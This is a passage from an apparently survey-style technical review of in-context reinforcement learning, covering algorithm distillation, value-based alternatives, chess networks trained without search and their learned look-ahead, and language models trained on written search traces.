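The transformers did worst on Q-learning when runs were longer than those in training. They had trained on at most 16 steps of Q-learning, 16 pulls of UCB and four tool uses by the planner. The researchers then doubled the steps and pulls, and raised the tool uses to between five and eight. The action error rose by 0.051 for Q-learning, 0.013 for the planner and 0.010 for UCB. A model imitating this Q-learner would have an error of 0.067 if it misidentified the learner's preferred action about 7% of the time.

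Wu and colleagues had predicted this pattern from the structure of the algorithms. UCB's state is a sum over past pulls, and a Bayesian learner's beliefs also come from adding up evidence, so attention can combine all the steps at once. Each Q-learning update depends on the Q-table left by the previous one, and their general construction needs more layers as the run gets longer. Q-learning degraded most with all five random seeds. This matters for algorithm distillation because its source algorithms usually build each update on the previous one, and they run for far more than 32 steps.

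None of this proves the transformers run the algorithms step by step. A decoder can find information that the network never uses, and Wu and colleagues say their probes don't identify a unique internal algorithm. The tests also used small tasks of the same kind as in training, so they don't show what the models would do on very different tasks.

A further experiment separates how a model interprets evidence from how it acts on it. Wu and colleagues trained transformers on the tool-using task with no source to imitate, rewarding one model for its final answer and another for immediate progress at each step. They compared the models on 1,024 histories where the full planner and a rule that looks only one tool use ahead choose differently. The model rewarded for final answers agreed with the planner 89% of the time, and the one rewarded for immediate progress agreed 11% of the time. Yet the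 planner's beliefs could be decoded from both models about equally well. Finding an accurate learning rule inside a model is therefore not enough to predict its choices.

A model trained to imitate the planner agreed with it 93% of the time on the same histories. Krueger had argued that imitating a planner should produce one, and in this small setting it did. Krueger also worried that the copy might lose the planner's limits. The test gives no evidence about this, because the prompt stated exactly how much budget and how many tool uses the model had left.

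### Inside a trained navigator

Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, tried to identify the procedure the model uses. Like Lee and colleagues, they trained transformers to predict the best actions, using three-layer models in two environments, a 5×5 grid and a branching maze. Every situation looked different in every task, so the models couldn't rely on familiar landmarks. Given a record of exploration in which the goal appeared only once, the grid model often went straight to it. When the record contained only a roundabout route, the model took a shortcut in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random choices.

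The model did not seem to plan, although such behavior looks like planning and researchers had concluded from the behavior of earlier agents that they planned. Fang and Rajan blocked the model's access to parts of its record, including the steps between its current position and the goal, which a planner would need. The model still chose correctly, and depended mainly on memories near those two places. It also did not seem to learn values in the usual way. In the maze, Fang and Rajan could decode reliable values only within two or three steps of the reward, too close to guide the model from farther away.

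In the grid, the model seems to combine remembered steps into a map with coordinates, calculate the direction from its position to the goal, and move that way. In the maze, it appears to mark the memories that lie on the path between the entrance and the reward. If its current position is on that path, it reads the correct turn from the marked memory. Otherwise, it heads back toward the entrance. That default works because only 6 of the maze's 127 positions require a left or right turn. In both cases, the model does much of the computation while it reads the record, and stores the results alongside the memories to use when it acts.

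These procedures are more elaborate than the shortcut that Marks suspected in the dark rooms, and they do learn from experience. But each one relies on facts about its family of tasks that the model learned in training. The training grids never contained walls, so a model that heads toward the goal would presumably walk into a wall if one were added. Fang and Rajan did not test this, and a model trained on learning histories might work differently, since it has to predict a learner's mistakes as well as its successes.

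## Does the copy fall short of its source or surpass it?

A copy can surpass its source by learning faster or by ending up better at the task. In Laskin and colleagues' experiments, the copies learned new tasks from less experience than their sources needed, but the sources finished with slightly higher returns. Neither comparison is quite even. The copy has already seen thousands of similar tasks when it starts a new one, while the source starts from random weights. But the source ends up with separate weights for each task, and a single copy has to handle all of them.

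### Leaving episodes out of the record

Some of the copy's speed comes from how the researchers recorded the source. Their A3C learner trained one policy with 100 actors at once, and their DQN learner used 16, but they saved each actor's history separately. If the A3C policy masters a task after 100,000 episodes in total, each actor has played only 1,000, and its history shows the full improvement over those episodes. A model that imitates that history at the recorded pace needs a hundredth of the experience that the whole learner used.

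The record leaves out the experience of the other 99 actors, so the copy has to compensate with what it learned from other tasks. This is easy in the dark rooms, where a single reward reveals the position of a goal.

Laskin and colleagues found a similar gain with a source that had only one actor. They trained the source on 2,048 Dark Key-to-Door tasks for 2,000 episodes each, then kept every tenth episode, leaving 200 per task. A model trained on these shortened histories learned new tasks much faster than the source did. Its training objective was still log loss, but the shortened histories trained it to imitate a hypothetical agent that improves as much in one episode as the source did in ten.

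Dropping episodes also makes the improvement easier to learn. For small improvements, the training signal grows with the square of the improvement, so a context that covers ten times as much progress gives a signal about 100 times as strong.

This cannot work for every task, because the source may have needed the episodes that the researchers removed. Suppose one lever pays 50% of the time and another pays 55%, and a source pulls each 800 times before settling on the one that has paid more. It will pick the better lever about 98% of the time. In a record that keeps one pull in ten, the source seems to settle after 80 pulls of each. A copy that settles after 80 pulls of each in its own run has a tenth of the evidence the source had, and will pick the better lever only about 74% of the time.

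Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, treat the share of episodes to keep as a setting that developers must tune. They kept between one in ten and one in four, depending on the task. They report that keeping too few makes in-context learning unstable, while keeping too many increases the compute needed for training and may slow the copy down.

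### Improvement without a learner

The improving history can also be made without a learning algorithm. Son, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, mention noise distillation, by Zisman and colleagues, which builds artificial histories by adding noise to a policy and gradually removing it. In the first episodes, there is so much noise that the agent acts almost at random.

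Suppose a policy has learned a four-step route to the goal in Dark Room. The noise level is the probability, at each step, that a random choice among the five actions replaces the policy's own.

| Noise level | Chance of following the route exactly |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.16% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 10% | 72% |
| 0% | 100% |

The policy knew the route from the beginning and never responded to a reward. In this order, the episodes look like the history of an agent learning where the goal is, but only because the agent stumbles less often in the later ones. The hand-designed teacher of Kwon and colleagues at least searched for rewards and changed its behavior when it found one.

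A model trained only to imitate such records can still learn to improve in context, even though no learner produced them. It doesn't know where the goal is, so it has to use the rewards in its context to predict where the policy will go next. A developer therefore cannot rule out in-context reinforcement learning by checking that no learning algorithm produced the training data. Records in which later attempts tend to go better may be enough. The method needs a policy to add noise to, and the example works only because that policy already solves the task.

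Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2025), in *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL*, tried another way to create an artificial history, by sorting randomly ordered episodes from lowest to highest return. They report that this worked for some tasks, though the order depends on how heavily later rewards are discounted.

### Copying the source's slowness

Son and colleagues focus more on where copies fall short. Most learning algorithms change a policy gradually, and some deliberately limit each change to keep training stable. PPO, a widely used algorithm of this kind, was the source in most of their experiments. Suppose an agent reaches a goal for the first time by a four-step route, and the next update raises the probability of each correct step from 20% to 25%. The chance of repeating the route rises from 0.16% to only 0.39%. An agent that remembered the route could have gone straight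 back. A faithful copy of the algorithm will wander nearly as much as its source. Removing nine episodes in ten shortens the wandering but does not eliminate it.

Their remedy is to have the model predict the environment as well as the source. Given the context and a possible action, it predicts the reward, the next observation and the total reward for the rest of the episode. The training loss is

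$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{dynamics}},$$

where the second term is the log loss on these extra predictions and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A slow learner's record is still good data for this purpose, because a door opens in the same way whether or not the agent had a good reason to try it.

To choose an action, the model predicts what would follow from each of several candidates and repeats this for later steps. It keeps the ten partial plans with the highest predicted return, takes the first action of the best one, and plans again. For robot tasks with frequent rewards, it was enough to sample ten actions and take the one with the highest predicted return.

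The table gives success rates, in percent, on new versions of five simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. The In-Context Decision Transformer is a related imitation method that makes high-level decisions, each of which guides several actions.

| Method | Reach | Push | Pick and place | Sweep | Insert peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm distillation | 86 | 88 | 96 | 67 | 73 |
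| The same with planning | 84 | 87 | 97 | 71 | 83 |
| In-Context Decision Transformer | 100 | 94 | 95 | 96 | 76 |
| The same with planning | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 |

Planning raised the average for algorithm distillation from 82% to 84%, with most of the gain on one task. Planning helped more in the dark rooms. Models trained to predict the environment but run without planning did about as well as ordinary imitators, so the extra training alone was not enough.

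The choice of source algorithm mattered far more than planning. When Son and colleagues replaced PPO with another standard algorithm, SAC, the Decision Transformer's average success fell from 92% to 34%, and planning raised it only to 36%. They had not tuned SAC for these tasks, so the result is weak evidence about SAC itself, but it shows how much a copy can depend on the quality of the histories it learns from.

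With planning, the argument for imitation still applies to the training loss, which gives no credit for earning reward. But the system now chooses actions by searching for the highest predicted return. This makes it an optimizer under the definition of Hubinger and colleagues, although the researchers programmed the search and it did not emerge from training.

The copied policy limits this search only in some versions. An action that the copy would take 1% of the time appears at least once in ten samples about 9.6% of the time, and the planner will then take it if its predicted return is the highest. In the dark rooms, the planner considers all five actions at every step, so it can choose one that the source would almost never take. The planner will also tend to choose actions whose return the model overestimates, a common risk when maximizing an imperfect measure.

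### Putting reward into the loss

Other researchers change the training objective itself. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, start from the kind of record that companies often have, in which many users act with moderate skill and nobody visibly improves. Plain imitation of such data gives a moderately skilled policy. They keep the log loss but count some actions more than others:

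$$-\sum_t e^{A(s_t,a_t)/\eta}\, \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Here $A(s,a)$ is the advantage of an action, which is how much more reward it leads to than the source's average behavior in situation $s$. The number $\eta$ controls how strongly the advantage counts. For a source with probabilities $q(a \mid s)$, the best policy under this loss gives each action a probability proportional to

$$q(a \mid s)\, e^{A(s,a)/\eta}.$$

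Korbak and colleagues derived the same form for reward maximization with a KL penalty, where $\eta$ is the strength of the penalty, and Dong and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their method. Training with this weighted imitation loss optimizes the model for reward, and a developer can strengthen that optimization by lowering $\eta$, which Dong and colleagues set to 1 throughout.

In practice the advantages are unknown, and each task may have only a few episodes of data. Dong and colleagues therefore trained two more transformers to estimate the advantages from the context. They tested the method in a 10×10 dark room, with 80 goals for training and 20 for testing. Each action in the training data came from either an optimal policy or a random one, mixed so that the average return stayed below 30% of the best possible. A model that imitated this data without weighting did poorly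 on new goals. The weighted version started behind algorithm distillation, which had complete SAC learning histories to imitate, but overtook it within 40 episodes.

Much like the records used in noise distillation, these records mix a good policy with random actions. But the amount of noise stays the same throughout, so the record contains no improvement for an imitator to copy, and the reward has to enter through the weights. Dong and colleagues still need sources that earn a reasonable amount of reward. They consider it highly unlikely that a model could infer near-optimal actions from random behavior alone.

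Tarasov and colleagues go further and replace action prediction with value learning. Their models use the same kind of transformer and the same fixed records, but they estimate the future reward $Q(h,a)$ of taking action $a$ after history $h$. In the simplest version, based on DQN, training moves this estimate toward

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(h', a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward that followed and $h'$ is the history one step later. The model then takes the action with the highest estimate. This lets it combine parts of different attempts. If one agent found its way into a corridor and turned back, and another started in the corridor and found the goal, the high value of the corridor carries over to the first agent's route. An imitator would have learned that the first agent turned back.

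The comparison covered more than 150 datasets, mostly from Dark Room tasks and simulated robots. Each method's score is its return over a whole run of test episodes, as a share of what an expert would get. On new Dark Room tasks, the DQN version scored 16.6% higher than algorithm distillation on average, and a version using conservative Q-learning (CQL) scored 28.8% higher. Tuning probably doesn't explain the advantage, since the value-learning methods received less tuning than algorithm distillation.

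Data quality made a large difference. When Tarasov and colleagues kept only the first third of each learning history, algorithm distillation never scored above 0.4, and all the value-learning methods did significantly better. When they kept only the last third, where the source was already close to its best, algorithm distillation was competitive if the data covered enough tasks. This is surprising because expert distillation had failed in similar rooms, but the late histories may still have contained enough failed attempts to learn from.

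The DQN version is no longer imitation in any useful sense, since nothing in its loss draws it toward the source's behavior. CQL lies in between. For a small set of actions, it adds a penalty proportional to

$$-\log \frac{e^{Q(h,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(h,a')}},$$

where $a$ is the action the source took. This is the log loss of an imitator that prefers actions with higher estimated value, so a large penalty brings the method close to algorithm distillation and a small one brings it close to DQN. On the simulated robots, value learning with no such restraint did worse than algorithm distillation, while a version with an added imitation term did better. Imitation was useful there because it kept the model near actions whose results the data contained. For a developer who wants performance, the best objective on this evidence is usually a mixture of the two.

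### More data and longer tasks

An alternative to changing the objective is to collect more histories. XLand-100B (Nikulin and colleagues, 2025) is one of the large collections of learning histories, drawn from a grid world where each task has its own rules. According to Tarasov and colleagues, algorithm distillation reached an average return of about 0.4 on the full dataset. When they trained on 1% of it, algorithm distillation reached 0.21 and value learning reached 0.39 to 0.45. Changing the loss therefore improved returns roughly as much as using 100 times the data. The comparison puts value learning at a slight disadvantage, because the models trained on the full dataset had 500 test episodes in which to improve, while those trained on 1% had 150.

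Longer tasks are also difficult because a context that spans several episodes takes a lot of computation to process. The compressed memory of Ma and colleagues reduces that computation. On Meta-World tasks with 100 steps per episode, their model needed about 131 million arithmetic operations to choose an action, compared with 1.84 billion for ordinary algorithm distillation, and its success rate was generally as high or higher. In Dark Key-to-Door the reduction was smaller, a little under 60%.

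Better memory did not make up for a weak source. Ma and colleagues used PPO as the source for Dark Key-to-Door, where it struggled with the rare rewards even when it could see its last eight observations at once. Both kinds of copy performed well below two methods that had extra information, one about the best actions and the other about the target return. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to the source.

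Beaussant and Mounsif replaced the transformer with Mamba, a recurrent design whose cost grows in proportion to the length of the context and not with its square. They tested it on four simulated robots with continuous movements:

- A two-part arm has to reach a hidden target in episodes of 50 steps. The copy came close to its source.
- A human-like arm has to push an object to a hidden location in 100 steps. The copy fell short of its source, though even models with short contexts did well almost immediately.
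- A two-legged runner has to find out how fast it should run, in episodes of 200 steps. Only a model whose context held an entire shortened learning history really learned, and it still fell short.
- A four-legged robot has to find out which direction to run in, also in 200 steps. Longer contexts helped, but the copy again fell short.

Mamba outperformed a transformer of similar size on all four, by a wide margin in the pushing task and with the four-legged robot. The gap between copy and source may depend as much on the data as on the length of the tasks. Beaussant and Mounsif trained on between 15 and 70 tasks for each robot, whereas Laskin and colleagues got their best results in Dark Key-to-Door with more than 1,000.

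A copy may also reproduce its source's flaws. Some of the algorithms that Beaussant and Mounsif considered learn quickly but suffer sudden drops in performance. They worried that a copy would reproduce these drops, so for some robots they chose a slower but more stable source. They did not test whether the drops carry over to the copy.

### Unfamiliar teammates

The worst results so far come from a cooperative cooking game. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that controlled one cook in a kitchen shared with a partner it had not encountered before. Each cook sees only its immediate surroundings, the recipe changes after every delivery, and wrong deliveries reduce the score. The partner's policy stays fixed, so the model could in principle work out how the partner behaves and adapt to it.

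The training data came from PPO agents that learned to cook with 80 trained partners in each kitchen. The researchers kept the best histories, about 150 million steps per kitchen out of 1.2 billion. They tested the models with scripted partners, ranging from ones that contribute very little to ones that can do most of the work alone. The table gives average returns.

| Test | Algorithm distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer | Return-maximizing model | Random actions |
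|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partners | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| New partners and new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

The averages depend heavily on the partner. In four of the six familiar kitchens, the most capable partners earned between 35 and 40 points even when the other cook acted at random, which left the model little to add. The two widest kitchens are more informative. What the model learned through algorithm distillation helped in one, where it averaged 5.5 against 0.2 for random play, but hurt in the other, where it averaged −7.9 against 0.

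In almost every case, returns stayed flat over 100 episodes. Jing and colleagues tried longer contexts, larger models, a recurrent network and showing the model its partner's actions, but none produced steady improvement. The return-maximizing model learned from the same records and did not adapt either, so imitation is probably not the main cause of the failure. One possible cause is that trained partners behave very differently from scripted ones, but the problem persisted in further tests with trained partners that were new to the models.

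### Environments that change

All these tests keep the task fixed once it has begun. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* points out that when a task changes partway through, old experience can mislead a model, though it may become useful again if the earlier conditions return. Suppose the goal in a dark room moves after 50 episodes. Four episodes later, a model with a four-episode context will have no record of the old goal. A model with a much longer context will still have dozens of rewards pointing to the wrong square, and has to recognize that they are out of date. The longer contexts that help with difficult tasks could therefore make a model slower to adapt when conditions change.

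The survey argues that high average returns and success on new tasks do not show that a model can cope with such changes. It recommends measuring how quickly performance recovers after a change and how much outdated experience lowers it.

Tarasov and colleagues ran a related test in which the rules changed from place to place. They trained models on two versions of a large dark room with different rules; for instance, one version could reverse the directions of movement. They then put the models in a room where each half followed different rules, a combination that no training history had contained. Every method did worse in the mixed room than in a room with one set of rules. The value-learning models kept more of their performance than algorithm distillation. However, the versions designed to stay close to the data had no advantage, because the mixed room forced them into situations that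 the data did not cover.

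## Imitating expert players and search procedures

Most of the sources so far were still learning, or researchers had arranged their records to look that way. The record of an expert that has stopped learning shows no improvement, which is why expert distillation mostly failed. But such an expert may still optimize every time it acts. Before each move, a chess engine compares many possible continuations and picks the move that leads to the best one. The game record contains the move but not the comparison. A model that imitates such records might match the engine's choices by a method that needs less computation, or it might learn to compare continuations too.

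### A chess engine without its search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a chess engine's strength a network can copy. They took positions from 10 million Lichess games and had the engine Stockfish 16 search for 50 milliseconds on each legal move to estimate the percentage chance of winning. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million weights to predict 15.3 billion of these estimates. To play, the system predicts the chance of winning for every legal move and plays the move with the highest prediction, without searching the positions that might follow.

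| Player | Rating in a tournament of programs | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move (the source) | 2711 | 99.8% |
| AlphaZero with 400 search simulations per move | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Largest transformer, no search | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero's value network, no search | 1992 | 82.0% |

Memorization can't explain this strength, since nearly every game soon reaches a position that has not occurred in any earlier game. The copy is still clearly weaker than its source, Stockfish. It is rated 412 points lower, so under the standard rating formula it would score about 9% against Stockfish, counting a draw as half a point.

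The copy reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski avoid the word "grandmaster" for networks of this kind in *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026). They point out that online ratings run well above ratings from in-person games, and that nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

The lack of search is most visible when the copy is winning. If five moves all have a predicted value near 100%, those values don't show which one finishes the game. The copy may switch plans from one move to the next and end up with a draw. The training data recorded that Stockfish's search had found a win, but not the moves that led to it. For play on Lichess, the researchers worked around the problem by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions.

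The copy also plays worse in unfamiliar kinds of positions. A smaller version, with 9 million weights, was rated 2054 in ordinary chess but only 1539 in a variant that shuffles the pieces at the start. A search procedure, by contrast, works the same way from any starting position.

### Copying moves and copying values

Ruoss and colleagues also trained small models to imitate Stockfish's actions by predicting its chosen move instead of its evaluations. With the same number of training examples, the models that predicted evaluations were about 250 rating points stronger, enough to score about 81% against the move predictor.

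Ruoss and colleagues thought that models trained on chosen moves played worse than models trained on values mainly because a chosen move carries little information. Suppose three moves have winning chances of 62%, 61% and 5%. A model trained on the chosen move learns that the first is right and the other two are equally wrong, while a model trained on values learns that the second is nearly as good as the first and the third is a blunder. They suspected that training on the engine's preferences over all the moves would close most of the gap.

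A newer network fits that suspicion. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network on games that the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero had played against itself. Leela's search visits promising moves more often, and the network learns to predict each move's share of the visits. When it simply played its most probable move, the network had a rating of 2374, compared with 2299 for the largest transformer in the earlier work, and it took less than 2% of the computation. Choosing moves by predicted value raised its rating to 2466, a gain of 92 points, compared with 250 in the earlier work. The two projects differ in network design and training data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

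A player that uses predicted values has a small optimizer built in, because the researchers' code compares every legal move and picks the one with the best predicted value. A move predictor has no such step, so if it compares continuations at all, it must have learned to do so in training.

### Look-ahead inside the network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined an earlier Leela network with 109 million weights, playing without search. The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can check where it stores information. The team selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not. In a typical puzzle, the player sacrifices a piece on the first move, the opponent takes it on the second, and the player wins with a follow-up on the third.

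They ran three tests.

- They altered each puzzle slightly so that a different first move was best, then copied the numbers for one square from the altered puzzle into a run on the original. Doing this for the square where the third move lands reduced the odds of the correct first move by as much as a drop from 50% to 13%. Leaving aside the altered square and the first move's destination, the most important other square had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 37%.
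- They found a connection that carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Setting this one number to zero, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50% to 18% in more than a tenth of the puzzles.
- They trained a simple decoder to read the third move from the network's internal activity, and it was right 92% of the time.

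The network therefore computes information about future moves and uses it to choose the current one, although its training data contained only the results of searches. This somewhat supports Krueger's argument that a model imitating a planner will learn to plan. But Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles where look-ahead was especially likely, and they don't claim that the network uses it in every position.

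Cruz (2025) extended this finding in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, which found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was faint. When two lines of play were about equally good, disrupting the third move of one often made the network more likely to choose the other. This suggests that the network compares plans, but Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching, so it is unclear whether the network meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, which requires a search through possible plans.

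Even when the look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) checked which move the same network would choose after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer chose the solution but the final output did not. The solution was usually a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. All three of Jenner's tests still showed look-ahead in these puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 72% of the puzzles.

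They also ran Leela's search on these puzzles to see what a perfect copy would have done, and it put an average of 93% of its visits on the correct move. Quiet moves are usually right in ordinary games, and the network seems to have learned to favor them even in positions where they are wrong. It was more cautious than the search here only because it imitated the search poorly.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mistake in a newer Leela network. In a position where a one-move search would find checkmate with the queen, the network gave the mating move a probability of 29% and a pawn capture 36%. The paper traces this to too much emphasis on defending one of the network's own pawns.

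Miłosz and colleagues tried to correct such weaknesses by adding reward. They argue that imitating a search is the wrong training for a network that will play without one, because the search's visit counts are a noisy guide to the best move and a network playing alone reaches positions that the search would have avoided. They trained the released Chessformer network further on games against itself, with a penalty that kept it from dropping any move that the original network rated as promising. In this short run of 2,000 training steps, reward added little to what imitation had already achieved. The network solved 81% of four-move checkmates instead of 77%, and its rating rose by at most about 17 points, with a margin of error of 8.

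The choice of examples matters a lot. Miłosz and colleagues trained a comparison network only to imitate puzzle solutions. It became the best puzzle solver of all, with 96.8% correct, but its playing strength fell by about 258 points. Unlike most positions, puzzles always contain a winning move, so the network may have learned to attack when it should have waited.

### Copying the written steps of a search

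A chess network has to compare moves within a fixed number of layers, while a model that writes out its search can take as many steps as its context allows. To train such a model, researchers run an ordinary search program, record everything it tries as text, and have the model predict that text.

A common test is the game of Countdown, in which the player must combine a set of numbers by arithmetic, using each number once, to reach a target. With four numbers, the player can choose from 6 pairs at the first step, 3 at the second and 1 at the third, with 4 operations available each time. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) counts 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 possible paths.

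*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives an example in which a search program has to make 10 from 2, 3 and 5. It first multiplies 2 by 5, which gives 10 but leaves the 3 unused. Adding the 3 gives 13 and subtracting it gives 7, so the program backs up. It then multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6, but 6 and 5 make only 11 or 1, so it backs up again. Finally, it adds 2 and 3 to get 5, and adds the other 5 to get 10.

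A model trained only on answers would be given just the last two steps. To predict that the solution begins with 2 + 3, it must already have ruled out the other openings, which in effect means doing the whole search before it writes anything. At each point, a model trained on the full record only has to carry out the next operation, check the result against the target, or go back to an earlier set of numbers. The full record also includes examples of how to recover from a bad choice.

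*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared training on searches with training on answers alone, using 500,000 Countdown problems. The searches came from 12 simple programs and reached the target only 57% of the time, while the answer-only data contained a correct solution to every problem. On new sets of numbers, the model trained on searches solved 51% of problems, compared with 26% for the model trained on answers. The result was similar for targets that were absent from the training data, so the copied procedure also worked for new goals, at least within Countdown.

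After imitation alone, the model's accuracy was slightly below the average of the 12 programs it imitated, though it also had to do the arithmetic itself and made about two errors per search. Gandhi and colleagues then trained it further, either with a reward for correct and short searches or on its own successful attempts. This training took the model past the programs. The improved models solved 36% of the training problems that the original searches had failed on, including some that none of the 12 programs could solve.

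*Beyond A\** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to imitate a more efficient search program called $A^*$ (pronounced "A star"). At each step, $A^*$ extends the partial route with the lowest sum of two numbers, the cost so far and an estimate of the cost remaining. In a maze, the estimate is the distance to the goal ignoring walls, so a starting square two rows and one column from the goal has a cost of 0 and an estimate of 3. The training text records each square, with both numbers, when $A^*$ adds it to the list of candidates or finishes with it, and ends with the shortest route.

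The models reproduced this bookkeeping without a single error on more than 90% of new mazes, even though the records were thousands of tokens long. Even much larger models needed about ten times as many examples to do as well when trained only on the routes.

The researchers then shortened the search. They trained a model on a version of $A^*$ that breaks ties at random, so that the model would write different searches for the same problem. They sampled several searches for each training problem, kept any that found an optimal solution in less text than the original record, and trained the model on those. They repeated this process and called the resulting model Searchformer. It found an optimal solution to 93.7% of new Sokoban puzzles, in which a worker pushes boxes into place without getting them stuck. It also took 26.8% fewer search steps than $A^*$, on average.

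Every training step in Searchformer used log loss, but the researchers favored fast, correct searches when choosing examples. If a model's searches take 80, 100 and 120 steps equally often, and the researchers keep only those of 80, a good imitator of the new data will take 80 steps nearly every time. Repeating this process works like reward training, although the loss contains no reward. Laskin and colleagues also sped up a copy by shortening its training records, but they dropped episodes at fixed intervals, regardless of how well they had gone.

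*Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) describes a way to help a model whose search fails in Countdown. The method replaces one step of the model's search with a correct step from a known solution, deletes the later steps, and lets the model continue from there. The resulting record contains both the model's mistakes and a route to the answer.

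Models trained on written records of searches are the clearest case so far of an imitator becoming an optimizer. They try possible solutions and check each one against a stated goal, in steps that anyone can read. By contrast, a chess network's look-ahead took years of work to detect and is still hard to classify.

### Beating every teacher

A model can also outperform the experts it imitates without search or a reward signal. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses its title word for cases where a model earns more reward than the best expert it imitates.

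They first prove that exact imitation can't do this in their basic setting, where every expert labels the same positions equally often. With $k$ experts, the imitator with the lowest log loss gives each move the average of their probabilities,

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x).$$

Its expected reward is then the average of the experts' rewards, which can't be higher than the best expert's.

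The result changes when the model favors its most probable moves. In text generators, a setting called temperature controls how strongly it does so. In its usual form, a temperature of $\tau$ raises each probability $p$ to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from the probabilities it learned. Close to 0, it almost always takes the most probable move, which amounts to a vote among the experts.

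Suppose three players each face the same three positions, and each makes a mistake in a different one.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | mistake | best move | best move | 67% |
| Player B | best move | mistake | best move | 67% |
| Player C | best move | best move | mistake | 67% |
| Copy at temperature 1 | best move 67% of the time | 67% | 67% | 67% |
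| Copy at temperature 0.5 | best move 80% of the time | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Copy at temperature 0.1 | best move 99.9% of the time | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The vote fails when the players share their mistakes. Suppose A and B choose the same wrong move in each of positions 1 and 2, while C goes wrong only in position 3 and so finds two of the three best moves. At a temperature of 1, the copy finds the best move 44% of the time. Near 0, it chooses the shared wrong move in both of the first two positions, and its score drops to 33%, half of C's.

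The best move needs only more support than any single alternative, not a majority. If 10% of players find it and the others spread their choices evenly over 18 mistakes, each mistake gets 5% and the best move is the most common choice. A single player who knows the right move but often slips at random also produces a record in which the right move is the most common. If one player is good at openings and another at endgames, while each plays at random elsewhere, the copy can be good at both.

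Zhang and colleagues tested this with human chess games from Lichess. They trained models with 50 million weights on the text of the games, leaving out players above a certain rating. At a sampling temperature near 0, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions, which fits the idea that the vote mainly removes blunders.

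They suggest that the third model failed because its data was less varied. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes random errors, but a player rated 1500 may make errors that many others share. The players' moves did vary less in the data with the higher rating limit, but with only three models, this is weak evidence for the explanation. The exact size of the gain is also uncertain, because the people's ratings come from games against one another and the models' ratings come from games against Stockfish. In Ruoss and colleagues' work, the copy of Stockfish had ratings almost 600 points apart against people and against programs.

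Temperature has a large effect on stronger networks too. Sandmann and colleagues rated the older Leela network at 2268 when it played its most probable move and at 1367 when it sampled at a temperature of 1. The network learned from a search that deliberately spends some visits on inferior moves, rather than from a crowd of weak players, so much of the improvement from a low temperature can come from removing that exploration. Leela with its search is still far stronger than the network at either setting.

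Sampling at a low temperature also moves the model away from matching the source's distribution. Near a temperature of 0, a copy of the source that pulls the left lever 70% of the time always pulls left, as a reward maximizer would when left is the better lever. But if the source had preferred the worse lever, the copy would always pull that one. Lowering the temperature makes the source's most common choice more likely, which raises reward only where that choice is a good one. Arguments that imitation is safe because the copy's probabilities stay close to the source's therefore need further work before they apply to a low-temperature copy.

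Voting can improve on its sources less than a copied search can. Zhang and colleagues describe the effect of voting as "just denoising of errors" and say it is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. Each choice must already be common among the sources, although a whole game of such choices may be better than any source could play. A copied search can keep trying combinations until one reaches the target, even if no source ever solved that problem. A copy of an engine's evaluations falls in between. It applies to positions that nobody has seen, but it can't correct a wrong evaluation with more computation, and Ruoss and colleagues consider it unlikely to do much better than the engine that supplied its data.

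## Do language models learn from reward in context?

A lot of text records people learning. In a forum thread about a software bug, someone may try three fixes, report what each did, and find that a fourth works. A model that learns to predict such threads gets some of the same training as a distilled agent. But most text presents only the finished result, as an expert's record does, and expert distillation mostly failed. So it is hard to tell from the training data whether a language model will improve when it sees rewards for its own attempts.

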